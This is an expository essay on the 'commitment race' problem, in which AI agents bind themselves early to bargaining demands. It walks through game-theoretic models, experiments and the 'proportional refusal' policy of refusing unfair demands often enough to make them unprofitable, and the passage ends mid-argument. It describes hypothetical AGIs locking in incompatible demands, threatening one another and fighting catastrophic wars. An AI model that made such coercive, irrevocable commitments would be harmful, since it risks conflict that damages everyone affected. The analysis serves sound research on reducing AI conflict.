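# Would capable agents avoid premature bargaining commitments? Renegotiation, conditional commitment and the commitment-race problem

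## The commitment race and the reply that capable agents would avoid it

In bargaining, a party can sometimes gain by giving up its freedom to back down. If a seller has made herself unable to accept less than a certain price, and the buyer knows it, the buyer can only pay that price or go without. A commitment binds an agent to act a certain way later, even if it would then prefer not to. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The danger is that several agents commit to demands that together exceed what there is to divide, and then carry them out.

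The idea behind the commitment race predates worries about AI. Economists who wrote on bargaining had mostly asked what outcome would be fair, while Thomas Schelling studied the tactics. The Nobel Prize committee's account of his work (2005) highlights his observation that a bargainer may benefit from worsening its own options. For example, a general may burn the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat, and a firm's owners may have a manager with limited powers negotiate for them.

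AI researchers have taken up the subject because software may be able to bind itself far more firmly than people can. A person can break an oath, but an AI system might rewrite its own code, or build a successor that follows fixed instructions and let the other side inspect them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes in its April 2026 research agenda how this could go wrong. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Checking the other side takes time, so each locks in its demand before it sees that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, so the two end up in conflict, which is worse for both than some deal they could have made.

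A common answer is that agents clever enough to make such commitments would also be clever enough to foresee this. A very small game helps show what that answer assumes.

### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table shows driver A's payoff first, then driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
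| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The driver who swerves gets 2, but would get 0 by going straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random and goes straight a third of the time, so they crash in one case out of nine and average about 4.7 each. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by going straight.

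A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Every other cell in the table is a Pareto improvement on the crash. No Pareto improvement is available from any of those three cells, so game theorists call them efficient. The drivers therefore agree that they don't want to crash but disagree about what should happen instead. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on AI conflict, emphasizes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), which separates bargaining problems like this one from collective action problems, where everyone prefers the same alternative and only has to find a way to reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, the players can reach it by each promising to cooperate if and only if the other makes the same promise, but in Chicken they would still have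 to settle who gets the 7.

Each driver also chooses without knowing what the other will do. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B will go straight. Going straight is then worth 5.6 to A on average, and swerving is worth 5.2, so A goes straight. (A would swerve if the chance were above one in three.) A's choice is optimal ex ante, judged before the uncertainty clears. If B holds the same belief about A, B goes straight too, and they crash. Ex post, judged afterwards, both would have done better to swerve, though neither miscalculated. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines costly conflict in the ex post sense, as an outcome for which there is an available alternative that all the agents prefer. DiGiovanni warns that a conflict being costly in this sense doesn't show that the gamble was a bad one ex ante.

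Suppose A pulls out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see. B can now swerve and get 2 or go straight and get 0, so B swerves and A gets 7. This works because A can't put the wheel back, B sees it go in time to react, and B acts in its own interest. If A only shouts that it won't swerve, B has little reason to believe it, because A would still rather swerve and get 2 than crash if B went straight. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. The other side must also learn of the commitment before it acts. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet leadership builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks and plans to announce it some days after switching it on, but the attack comes before the announcement.

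If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, and no amount of regret on either side helps.

### Why agents might race

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo turned this into an argument about advanced AI. He starts from agents he calls consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than philosophers usually do. These agents choose entirely by expected consequences, and they don't care whether their options exist because somebody behaved badly earlier. Such an agent best-responds, meaning it does whatever serves it best given what it believes the others will do.

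Kokotajlo calls consequentialists both "bullies" and "cowards". A consequentialist will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat because resisting would leave it worse off. This cowardice makes early commitment advantageous, since anyone who knows that the other side will adapt can commit first to terms the other side dislikes but will accept. In a game of chicken, the driver without a steering wheel wins. When two parties divide a pie, the one that fixes its share first leaves the other to choose between the remainder and nothing.

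In daily life, reputation limits much of this. Even a purely calculating child will refuse to hand over lunch money if doing so invites the bully back tomorrow. Kokotajlo is concerned with cases where the stakes are high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, that such consequences don't matter. Repeated play doesn't automatically remove the advantage either. If both players begin by expecting A to respond to any departure from the arrangement A likes best with permanent punishment, B does best by accepting that arrangement.

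Being "first" in this race depends on what each agent has learned, not on clock time. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. If A binds itself in March and B binds itself in June without having learned anything about A, A gains nothing by committing earlier. But if B works out in January what A will commit to in March, B is already adjusting to a commitment A has not yet made. Knowing more about the other side can therefore be a handicap, because an ignorant agent that commits to "my plan or war" gets its way against a better informed one if the better informed one is a coward. Each agent thus has a reason to fix its position before it thinks very hard about its counterpart.

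Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where the parties never exchange a message and each simply reasons about, or simulates, what the other would do. Others may in effect be watching an agent think, so it can't bluff, and the longer it reflects, the more time it has in which it might learn something it would have to yield to. An individual agent can escape this pressure by becoming updateless, which means following the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. Kokotajlo likens this to making a bundle of commitments at once. But DiGiovanni points out that when two updateless agents meet, neither has let its demand depend on the other's, so they are back in a game of Chicken where each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

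Waiting still has value, because an agent that learns more and thinks longer will pick better commitments. Kokotajlo grants that agents will weigh this, but he claims that the incentives push each of them to commit sooner than would suit them all. The payoffs from Chicken illustrate this. Suppose each agent can either commit now, in ignorance, or wait. If both wait, they learn enough to settle on 6 each. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both commit, suppose their demands clash half the time, giving them 0 each, and are compatible the other half, giving them 6 each, for an average of 3. Each agent then does better by committing whatever the other does, getting 7 rather than 6 if the other waits, and an average of 3 rather than 2 if the other commits. So both commit and average 3, when they could have had 6 each by waiting. If the chance of a clash rises above two in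 three, committing becomes worse than waiting when the other agent commits, and the decision about when to commit becomes a game of Chicken itself.

Kokotajlo compares the commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab the larger part of a growing pot or let it grow. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to grab just before the other does. Players who reason backwards from the end therefore grab immediately.

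His example of how this ends in disaster involves two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly AIs with human-level ability across the board, that mean to defend themselves. Each thinks briefly about game theory and commitment races, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are formulas for picking a fair deal. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When the two AIs meet many years later, they fight an all-out war.

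Even a small gap between the two standards can lead to incompatible demands. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing a pie. A values every slice equally, while B values the first slices most, with a benefit that grows with the square root of its share. Nash's formula gives A about 67% of the pie and B 33%, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula gives A about 62% and B 38%. If each AI holds to the formula that favours it, their demands total about 105%, and each sees the other as the bully even though both are asking only for what they consider fair.

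Kokotajlo did not present such wars as the default outcome. He labelled the post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and argued for concern because of the size of the stakes. He also addressed the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He replied that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code and can more easily make it credible, that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human, and that reputation may restrain AIs less.

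### The reply

Kokotajlo anticipated the obvious response that no advanced agent would be so stupid, and others have since developed it further. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, with naming the general view the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". This hypothesis holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The Center calls the opposing claim "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", meaning that an AI could be capable enough to get into a conflict that harms it without being capable enough to avoid one.

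Clifton suggests that an AI could make copies of itself and let its counterpart examine them until the counterpart is satisfied about what commitments the AI has in place. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton offers these ideas mainly as remedies for two other causes of conflict, private information about each side's strength or resolve and the inability to make a binding peace. He treats incompatible commitments separately, because even agents that can inspect each other very well will sometimes have to commit without being sure what others have committed to.

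The boldest statement of the reply is the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It argues that agents have ample time to think, even though each must settle its commitments before it reads the other side's and before its own deliberation grows too large for anyone else to simulate. Superintelligent agents would use that time to guess each other's demands well, so any overlap would be small. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent seems to lose nothing by making an exception for opponents who became immovable without foreseeing the exception, and if agents do make it, blind stubbornness benefits an agent after all.

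The reply does not depend on that one post, and its strongest form is roughly as follows. A capable agent can follow Kokotajlo's reasoning as well as Kokotajlo can. It sees that blind commitments may leave everyone with the conflict outcome that everyone wants to avoid, so it has good reason not to fix a demand early. It can wait, or make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what others do or have committed to, or on what it learns later. It can also make a revocable demand, which it will lower if it finds that the other side's demand is firm. It knows that its counterparts are capable too and will reach the same conclusion, and it can inspect them to make sure. If everyone stays flexible, nobody has to race to commit first. An agent that couldn't work this out would fall for so many other arguments for acting before it's too late that it would never become powerful enough to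 do much harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, would add that capable agents don't reward early commitments.

Many who worry about commitment races accept much of this reply as a prediction. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. The Center's 2026 agenda likewise predicts that AIs will adopt safeguards against costly bargaining failures by default, though it does not call this overwhelmingly likely. The disagreement is about how much confidence to place in the argument, which needs five premises.

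1. Foresight: before they bind themselves, agents see that early commitments can clash and what a clash would cost.
2. Preference for flexibility: having seen this, each agent does better by its own lights to keep its position open than to fix it.
3. Expectation: each agent expects the others to stay flexible as well.
4. Verification: agents can check one another's flexibility, and can do so in time for the answer to matter.
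5. Maturity: agents reach this level of reasoning before they make, or inherit, commitments that they can't undo.

Foresight and maturity are aspects of one agent's competence, so a developer could in principle test for them by studying a single system. The developer would check whether it recognises a commitment race when it meets one, and whether it does so before anyone has given it the power to bind itself. Kokotajlo's reply to the objection that premature commitment would be stupid concerns maturity. He thinks agents may commit while they are still less wise than they will later be.

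Expectation and verification depend on how several agents interact, so no study of one agent alone can establish them. The same is true of the preference for flexibility, which depends on the other agents as well as on one agent's good sense. However well driver A reasons, its best choice depends on B. A did better to go straight when the chance of B going straight was one in five, but would have done better to swerve if that chance had been one in two.

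## One-shot bargaining models in which rational players commit anyway

Foresight alone doesn't make players keep their options open. Economists have built bargaining models in which both players understand the whole game, know that the other is rational, and know that incompatible demands would leave them both with nothing, yet they commit to such demands most of the time. These players have all the foresight that the reply asks for, but they still don't prefer to stay flexible, because each does at least as well by committing, given what it expects of the other.

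### Schelling's crossed letters

The models go back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes bargaining as a struggle over who can bind themselves. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If she says she won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe her, because it isn't true. So she makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which she forfeits $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost her more than $21,000 in total, so she would rather walk away. The seller's best option is to find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling notes that the buyer could make this harder by betting with many people.

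He then supposes a culture in which anyone can bind themselves completely, at no cost, by saying "cross my heart". If buyer and seller meet face to face, whoever says it first wins. If they bargain by letter, a promise binds its author on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling says that each party must take this possibility into account, but he doesn't calculate how they should do so or how often the letters would clash. He adds that being unreachable by post can help, as long as the other side knows it. The other side then knows that its letter can't deter the unreachable party, so only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

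### Crawford's uncertain commitments

The economist Vincent Crawford formalized these ideas in 1982. In his model, two players announce their demands at the same time without knowing how hard it will be to back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a real example of this uncertainty. When the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made conflicting demands over an anti-corruption bill, nobody knew which side the public would support. Hazare won so much support that retreating would have badly damaged his credibility, and the government gave way.

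Dutta also sets out a simplified version of Crawford's model. Announcing a demand is free. If the two demands add up to more than the pie, each player privately learns what backing down would cost it. With probability *q* the cost is larger than the pie, so the player is stuck with its demand, and otherwise backing down is free. Each player then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, neither gets anything.

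Suppose *q* is 0.4. In one equilibrium, each player demands 70% of the pie. Both are stuck 16% of the time (*q*²), and each gets 42% of the pie on average. They would do better with an even split, but neither can bring one about alone, since a player who asked for only what the other's demand left would get 30%.

They could not both ask for half in equilibrium, because one of them could ask for somewhat more while leaving enough that the other would give way if free to. She would gain when only she is stuck, which happens 24% of the time, and lose everything when both are stuck, which happens 16% of the time. If she were free, she could still accept half. Dutta shows that whenever *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict.

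For higher values of *q* this argument fails, but an equilibrium with conflict still exists. At *q* = 0.9, each player demands 95% of the pie, and they lose all of it 81% of the time. Each still averages 9.5% of the pie, so neither would do better by giving in from the start, which would bring only the 5% that the other has left.

Dutta finds that conflict in this version does not require private information about who is stuck. Even if both costs become public before the players decide whether to back down, conflict remains possible for every *q* strictly between 0 and 1, and is unavoidable when *q* is below one half.

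### Ellingsen and Miettinen's irrevocable commitments

Crawford's players gamble that they will be stuck with their commitments and the other side will not. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) showed that conflict can arise without this gamble. In the basic version of its model, players can make commitments that never fail and that nobody can undo. An earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concludes that two negotiators can fail to agree even when the size of the surplus and the rationality of both are common knowledge, meaning that both know these things, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

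Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the game. The players simultaneously choose whether to stay flexible or pay a small cost *c* to commit to a share of the pie. If both stay flexible, they divide the pie in a way both know in advance. If only one commits, it gets the share it demanded and the flexible player gets the rest. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the pie, neither gets any, and both still pay *c*.

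Suppose two players split a pie evenly if both stay flexible. Each values the whole pie at 1 and half of it at 0.7, because the first slices matter most, so an even split gives each player 0.7. Making a commitment lowers a player's payoff by 0.03.

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponent does. A rational player never uses such a strategy, and a player who knows its opponent is rational can eliminate the opponent's strictly dominated strategies too. Pei credits Ellingsen and Miettinen with the following argument, which eliminates strictly dominated strategies twice.

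A flexible player gets half the pie if the other player is flexible, and whatever remains if the other commits. Committing to half or less can't improve on either result, and it subtracts 0.03 from the player's payoff. So each player knows that if the other commits at all, it will demand more than half.

A moderate demand, such as three quarters of the pie, is worth about 0.87. It clashes with every commitment the other side might still make, since all of those exceed half. It is therefore no less likely to clash than a demand for everything, and it brings less against a flexible opponent. A player does better by demanding everything 87% of the time and staying flexible otherwise. Against a flexible opponent, this mixture averages about 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the moderate demand. Against a committed opponent, it loses at most 0.026 on average, compared with 0.03. The same reasoning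 rules out every demand short of the whole pie, so each player either stays flexible or demands everything.

### How often they clash

In two of the remaining equilibria, the players avoid conflict and none of the pie is wasted. One player commits to demanding everything and gets 0.97, while the other stays flexible and gets nothing, because committing as well would leave it with −0.03. Each player would rather be the one who commits, but their positions are identical, so nothing in the game determines which one does.

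In the third equilibrium both players randomise. Let *p* be the probability that the other player stays flexible, and *u* the value of the flexible split. Staying flexible is worth *pu* on average, since a flexible player gets *u* from a flexible opponent and nothing from a committed one. Committing is worth *p* − *c*. A player will randomise only if the two are equally good:

*pu* = *p* − *c*, so *p* = *c* / (1 − *u*).

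With *u* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.03, each player commits 90% of the time, so they clash 81% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 0.07, a tenth of what each would get if both stayed flexible.

Neither player can escape this by staying flexible. If A always stayed flexible and B didn't know, A would still average 0.07. If A could prove its flexibility to B, B would commit every time and A would get nothing. The reply to the commitment-race problem depends on agents being able to verify one another's flexibility, but in this game a player who proves its flexibility gives the other a reason to commit and take everything.

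Making commitment cheaper makes matters worse:

| Cost of committing | Each player commits | They clash | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 0.03 | 90% | 81% | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 93% | 0.02 |

Committing gains a player 0.3 if the other is flexible and nothing if the other has committed. If the cost of committing is above 0.3, both players stay flexible. Below that, a player is indifferent only when the average gain from committing equals the cost. When the cost falls, the average gain has to fall too, so the other player must commit more often. This is bad news if, as Kokotajlo suggests, an AI can bind itself just by changing its code.

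The peaceful equilibria depend on commitments never failing, so even capable agents may have no such equilibrium to settle on. Ellingsen and Miettinen also consider commitments that hold only with probability *q* and otherwise leave the player flexible. If *q* is below 1 and the cost of committing is low enough, only one outcome survives the elimination of dominated strategies. In that outcome, both players try to commit to demanding everything, and they clash with probability *q*².

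With *q* = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, a player facing a flexible opponent gets an average payoff of 0.82 from trying to commit and 0.70 from staying flexible. If the opponent also tries to commit, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.35. Each player therefore tries to commit whatever it expects the other to do, and both average about 0.40 when they could have had 0.70 by staying flexible. The player who would have given way in a peaceful equilibrium now has a reason to try to commit too, because the other's commitment may fail while its own holds.

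The very high conflict rates depend on how bad conflict is. A flexible player gets nothing against an opponent who demands everything, and nothing in a conflict, so clashing leaves a player only *c* worse off than giving way. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who swerves still gets 2. Suppose a clash also destroyed something worth 1 to each player, as a war might. By the same calculation, with commitments that never fail, each player would then commit about 21% of the time, and they would clash about 4% of the time. Players commit less often when conflict is worse, but they still commit, and a 4% chance of conflict is a lot if the stakes are large enough.

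### When greedy demands backfire

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a commitment's chance of holding doesn't depend on the size of the demand. Dutta shows that their results depend heavily on this assumption. In another version of his 2011 model, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the value of the pie, and both players observe it with a little error after making their demands. If they face the same uncertain cost and don't randomize their demands, conflict disappears.

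This happens because a greedy demand leaves the opponent less to accept, and so makes them less willing to back down. If one player has demanded noticeably more than the other, only the greedier player ever backs down. Each player therefore wants to demand a little less than the other, so no pair of incompatible demands is stable. Conflict also disappears if the players' costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

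This is encouraging for negotiators who can still back down if they accept a penalty, but less so for an AI that has built a successor to carry out a fixed demand. A greedier demand from the other side doesn't make that successor any firmer, so Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption fits this case better.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets players who fail to agree try again, for as many rounds as they need. Both know what they would lose by backing down, and the loss grows with the size of the concession. Players may still start with incompatible demands and agree only after a delay. Dutta gets immediate agreement by assuming that players avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another. As he explains, this rules out incompatible demands before anyone makes them, so he assumes much of what a defender of the reply would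 have to show.

In Dutta's model, when both players are equally patient and backing down is very costly for each, a player whose concession costs are twice the other's gets twice the other's payoff. Dutta takes these costs as given, but an agent that could choose its own would have a reason to raise them.

Ellingsen and Miettinen returned to the subject in 2014 with a model of commitments that wear off at random. Negotiators begin with incompatible demands, wait, and reach agreement once one side's commitment has lapsed. The deal is more equal when commitments lapse more quickly. Conflict in this model delays agreement rather than costing the parties everything, which is an improvement if they can tolerate the delay.

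With more than two parties, efficiency depends on the voting rule. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, let players declare in each round that they will reject anything below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only when there are few enough players and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, which makes sense because the others can leave out a player who demands too much. Two parties dividing a pie can't do this, since either can block a deal.

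*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) studies players who can give up the power to commit before playing a game. In games where one outcome is best for everyone, having this option leads them to that outcome. An example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone. Dutta and Ishii caution that the result doesn't extend to games in general. Giving up the power to commit would be risky in bargaining because, in Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, a player who visibly did so while its opponent kept the power would end up with nothing.

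### What people do in the laboratory

Few experiments have tested commitments of this kind. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In some sessions the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share, and in others both players could do so at the same time. Each student played 16 rounds, always against someone new.

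A purely self-interested responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer just the 2 euros it would get anyway, but no responder did this. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros and clustered around the even split. When both players could commit, most proposers also committed to about half, although in theory they had no reason to commit. In the late rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version with commitments, while pairs playing without them still failed to agree fairly often.

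This is some evidence against the gloomiest predictions, at least for people. But it doesn't directly test Ellingsen and Miettinen's conflict result, because committing was free in the experiment and the standard refinement of the theory predicted agreement there too, only on much less equal terms. The students did show that a shared idea of fairness can keep simultaneous commitments compatible. Most settled on 6 euros each, although they could also have thought it fair to split only the gains from agreement, which would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5. They also had 16 rounds in which to learn what others would do. Two AIs making a single high-stakes commitment might have neither a shared standard of fairness nor any practice.

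Chlaß and Miettinen describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues. Responders chose both a minimum share and how much it would cost them to back down. They committed in the same way whether or not they learned of the proposer's commitment before choosing, so the risk of a clash apparently didn't influence them.

### What the models leave out

Ellingsen and Miettinen's players bargain only once, so they have no future dealings to protect. Pei, by contrast, finds equilibria in which patient players almost always make fair demands when each deal sets the starting point for the next. Players in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model also can't revise a commitment after seeing the other side's, or renegotiate if their commitments clash. They can commit only to a fixed share, so a player can't promise to take half if the other does the same.

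The models also assume that two flexible players will divide the pie without trouble. Real agents who both held back would still have to agree on a division, and if they expected that negotiation to go badly, they would have more reason to commit.

The dominance argument depends most on the assumption that a flexible player always gives way. Such a player accepts whatever the other side leaves, even if that is nothing, which makes it a coward in Kokotajlo's sense. Demanding the whole pie is attractive only because a flexible opponent will accept. If a player could be relied on to refuse such a demand, even some of the time, the demand would be less attractive to anyone considering it.

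## Refusing unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo's post that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when an opponent seems to have bound itself. The flexible player in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model fits that description. Yudkowsky thinks this player should refuse an unfair demand just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it, a policy we will call proportional refusal.

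### How the rule works

Suppose two players can share $10. The first demands part of it, and the second, the responder, either accepts the rest or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks $5 each would be fair, but the first player demands $6.

If the responder always accepted, anyone who knew this would demand at least $6 of the $10. If it always refused demands above $5, it would lose every deal with an opponent who thought $5.01 was fair. So it accepts a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than the $5 it could have had for certain by asking for an even split. The responder averages about $3.30, and about one deal in six fails.

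If the demand is for $9, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time, or about 55%. The demander again averages just under $5. The responder averages only 55 cents, and 45% of deals fail.

In general, the responder divides what it considers the demander's fair share by the amount demanded, and accepts with a probability slightly below that fraction. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests raising the fraction to the power of 1.01. The demander's average payoff then falls from $5 for a fair demand to $4.99 for a demand of $6 and $4.97 for one of $9. Without that small penalty, a greedy demand would earn as much on average as a fair one, and the demander would have no reason to prefer the fair one.

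The responder's probability of accepting doesn't depend on when its opponent committed. In Kokotajlo's race, committing first is an advantage because the other side adapts to whatever it learns. Here, even if the responder learns that its opponent committed a year ago to demanding $6 and can't back down, it still accepts with a probability just below 5/6. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, adds that an agent who foresees this has no reason to commit. Sending a representative with no authority to negotiate doesn't get the agent a better result either.

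In Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, with the numbers used earlier, committing to demand the whole pie brought a player 0.97 against a flexible opponent, while staying flexible brought 0.70. If flexible players refused such a demand 30% of the time, committing would bring only 0.67. If proportional refusal made smaller greedy demands unprofitable too, neither player would ever gain by committing. A responder loses nothing by refusing a demand for the whole pie, because accepting it would bring nothing, but refusing a demand for $6 out of $10 costs the responder $4.

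### What refusal costs

Once the demand for $6 has arrived, the responder does better by accepting than by refusing. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, therefore recommends accepting even $1, and an opponent who can predict this will offer $1. Yudkowsky favours what he calls logical decision theory, in which an agent also considers how its way of deciding affects those who predict it. Kokotajlo answered that an agent who reasons this way isn't a consequentialist in the narrow sense he meant, and that he expects agents worthy of being called rational to handle these cases well. He worries that the AIs people build may not be like that.

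The philosopher Derek Parfit described a stricter version of the policy in 1984. He imagined people who can't deceive one another and who normally do whatever is best for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats even when doing so is bad for everyone, because the others would give in. The others could defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who never give in. A threat-fulfiller who knows that someone is a threat-ignorer has no reason to threaten them.

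Parfit then puts a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer on a desert island. The threat-fulfiller had used a bomb to keep the other man as his slave, until the slave ended his slavery by turning himself into a threat-ignorer. One day the threat-fulfiller forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both men die. Parfit thought the slave was rational to acquire this disposition, since the risk was small and the benefit great, but irrational to act on it when the threat came. He returned to the case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) to test the views of David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it can be rational to act on it. Yudkowsky would side with Gauthier, but the outcome on the island is the same under either view of rationality.

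Proportional refusal carries much less risk than ignoring every threat. If the bomber values the coconut at 1 and being blown up at minus a million, the other man can make the threat unprofitable by refusing slightly more than one time in a million. Samin gives a less extreme example, based on Chicken. The fair payoff is 2, and a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and minus 100 if they crash. Even if the other driver swerves 97% of the time, going straight yields less than 2 on average.

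To cover such cases, the rule has to include the demander's payoff from conflict. If *F* is the demander's fair payoff, *D* is what it gets if its demand succeeds, and *C* is what it gets in a conflict, the responder accepts with a probability just below

(*F* − *C*) / (*D* − *C*).

Rare refusals are enough when conflict is terrible for the demander, but the responder must refuse more often the less the demander minds conflict. If a player who demands $9 instead of $5 would still get $4 from conflict, the responder could accept at most 20% of the time. The responder therefore loses the most from proportional refusal against the opponents who are most willing to fight.

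The responder also has to know the demander's payoffs fairly well. Samin recommends not giving in at all to a threat from someone whose payoffs are unknown, which brings back Parfit's problem. The responder must also know whether it is facing a demand at all. A driver should swerve for a boulder that happens to roll into the road, and, as Yudkowsky remarks, a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. One commenter on Samin's post objected that agents would then gain by making themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that a capable agent would not swerve for a boulder that somebody had made to influence it, but this works only if the agent can tell such a boulder from one that rolled into the road by chance.

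### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Both sides may refuse proportionally and still disagree about what split is fair. Suppose A thinks $5 each is fair, while B thinks it deserves more. Each asks for what it considers fair and refuses the other's demand as often as the rule requires.

| B thinks its fair share is | Deals that fail when B makes the demand | Deals that fail when A makes the demand |
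|---|---|---|
| $6 | 17% | 20% |
| $7 | 29% | 40% |
| $8 | 38% | 60% |

B gains nothing from its higher standard. Under all three standards, it averages just under $5 when it makes the demand. When A makes the demand, B averages about $4, $3 or $2, depending on the standard, though it could have had $5 by accepting. The rule therefore gives nobody a reason to adopt a self-serving idea of fairness. But if B sincerely holds such an idea, they waste a lot of money.

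Small disagreements do much less damage than they would under rigid demands. For example, the two AIs that divide a pie by the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formulas would fail to reach a deal about 7% of the time instead of every time, and less often if conflict were worse for them than having no deal.

Yudkowsky had already suggested a way to avoid even this gamble in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Under his proposal, an agent that can't get what it considers fair should accept less, but only if the other side also does worse than under the fair deal. Each agent draws up a list of acceptable outcomes. One agent's list might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), where the first number is its own payoff and the second is the other side's. Each step lowers its own payoff by 2 and the other side's by 1. The other agent draws up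 a similar list, starting from its own idea of fairness, and they look for an outcome on both lists.

Suppose A's list is the one above, and B thinks the fair outcome is 90 for A and 110 for B. B's list, with A's payoff still first, is (90, 110), (89, 108), (88, 106) and so on. After ten steps each, the lists meet at (80, 90). B would have got 100 by accepting A's standard, so it lost 10 by insisting on its own. If B had started from (80, 120), the lists would have met at (60, 80), which is even worse for B.

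No fight occurs, but the agents end up with a total of 170 when they could have had 200. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI and decision theory, suggested a less wasteful rule in the comments, under which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. That would give A 90 and B 100. But A's standard would then affect only B's payoff, and B's standard only A's. Another commenter pointed out that either could hurt the other without losing anything, and that even a slightly spiteful agent would do so. Yudkowsky's penalties encourage each side to be reasonable. Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky reports that Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can always reach an efficient outcome without giving someone an incentive to misreport its preferences.

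*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a mathematical condition under which such lists always share at least one outcome. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have a response that keeps the outcome in that set, and its acceptable responses must not jump abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. The players then choose a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for all of them.

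One of the post's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation brings each player 1 and mutual defection brings 0. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and for every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to lose a further 0.1. Their claims are incompatible, but they find an acceptable outcome in which each gets about 0.77, which is far better than a breakdown. This depends on both players having agreed to look for an outcome that neither finds exploitative.

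DiGiovanni argues that a player might prefer not to take part in a procedure for making concessions. He imagines Friendly, an AI that shares human values, bargaining with Clippy, an AI that doesn't. Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that Friendly will back down if they have no such procedure. Suppose the procedure would bring Clippy 90 and conflict would bring it nothing. If Clippy sees an 80% chance that Friendly will give in to a demand for 150, opting out has an expected value of 120.

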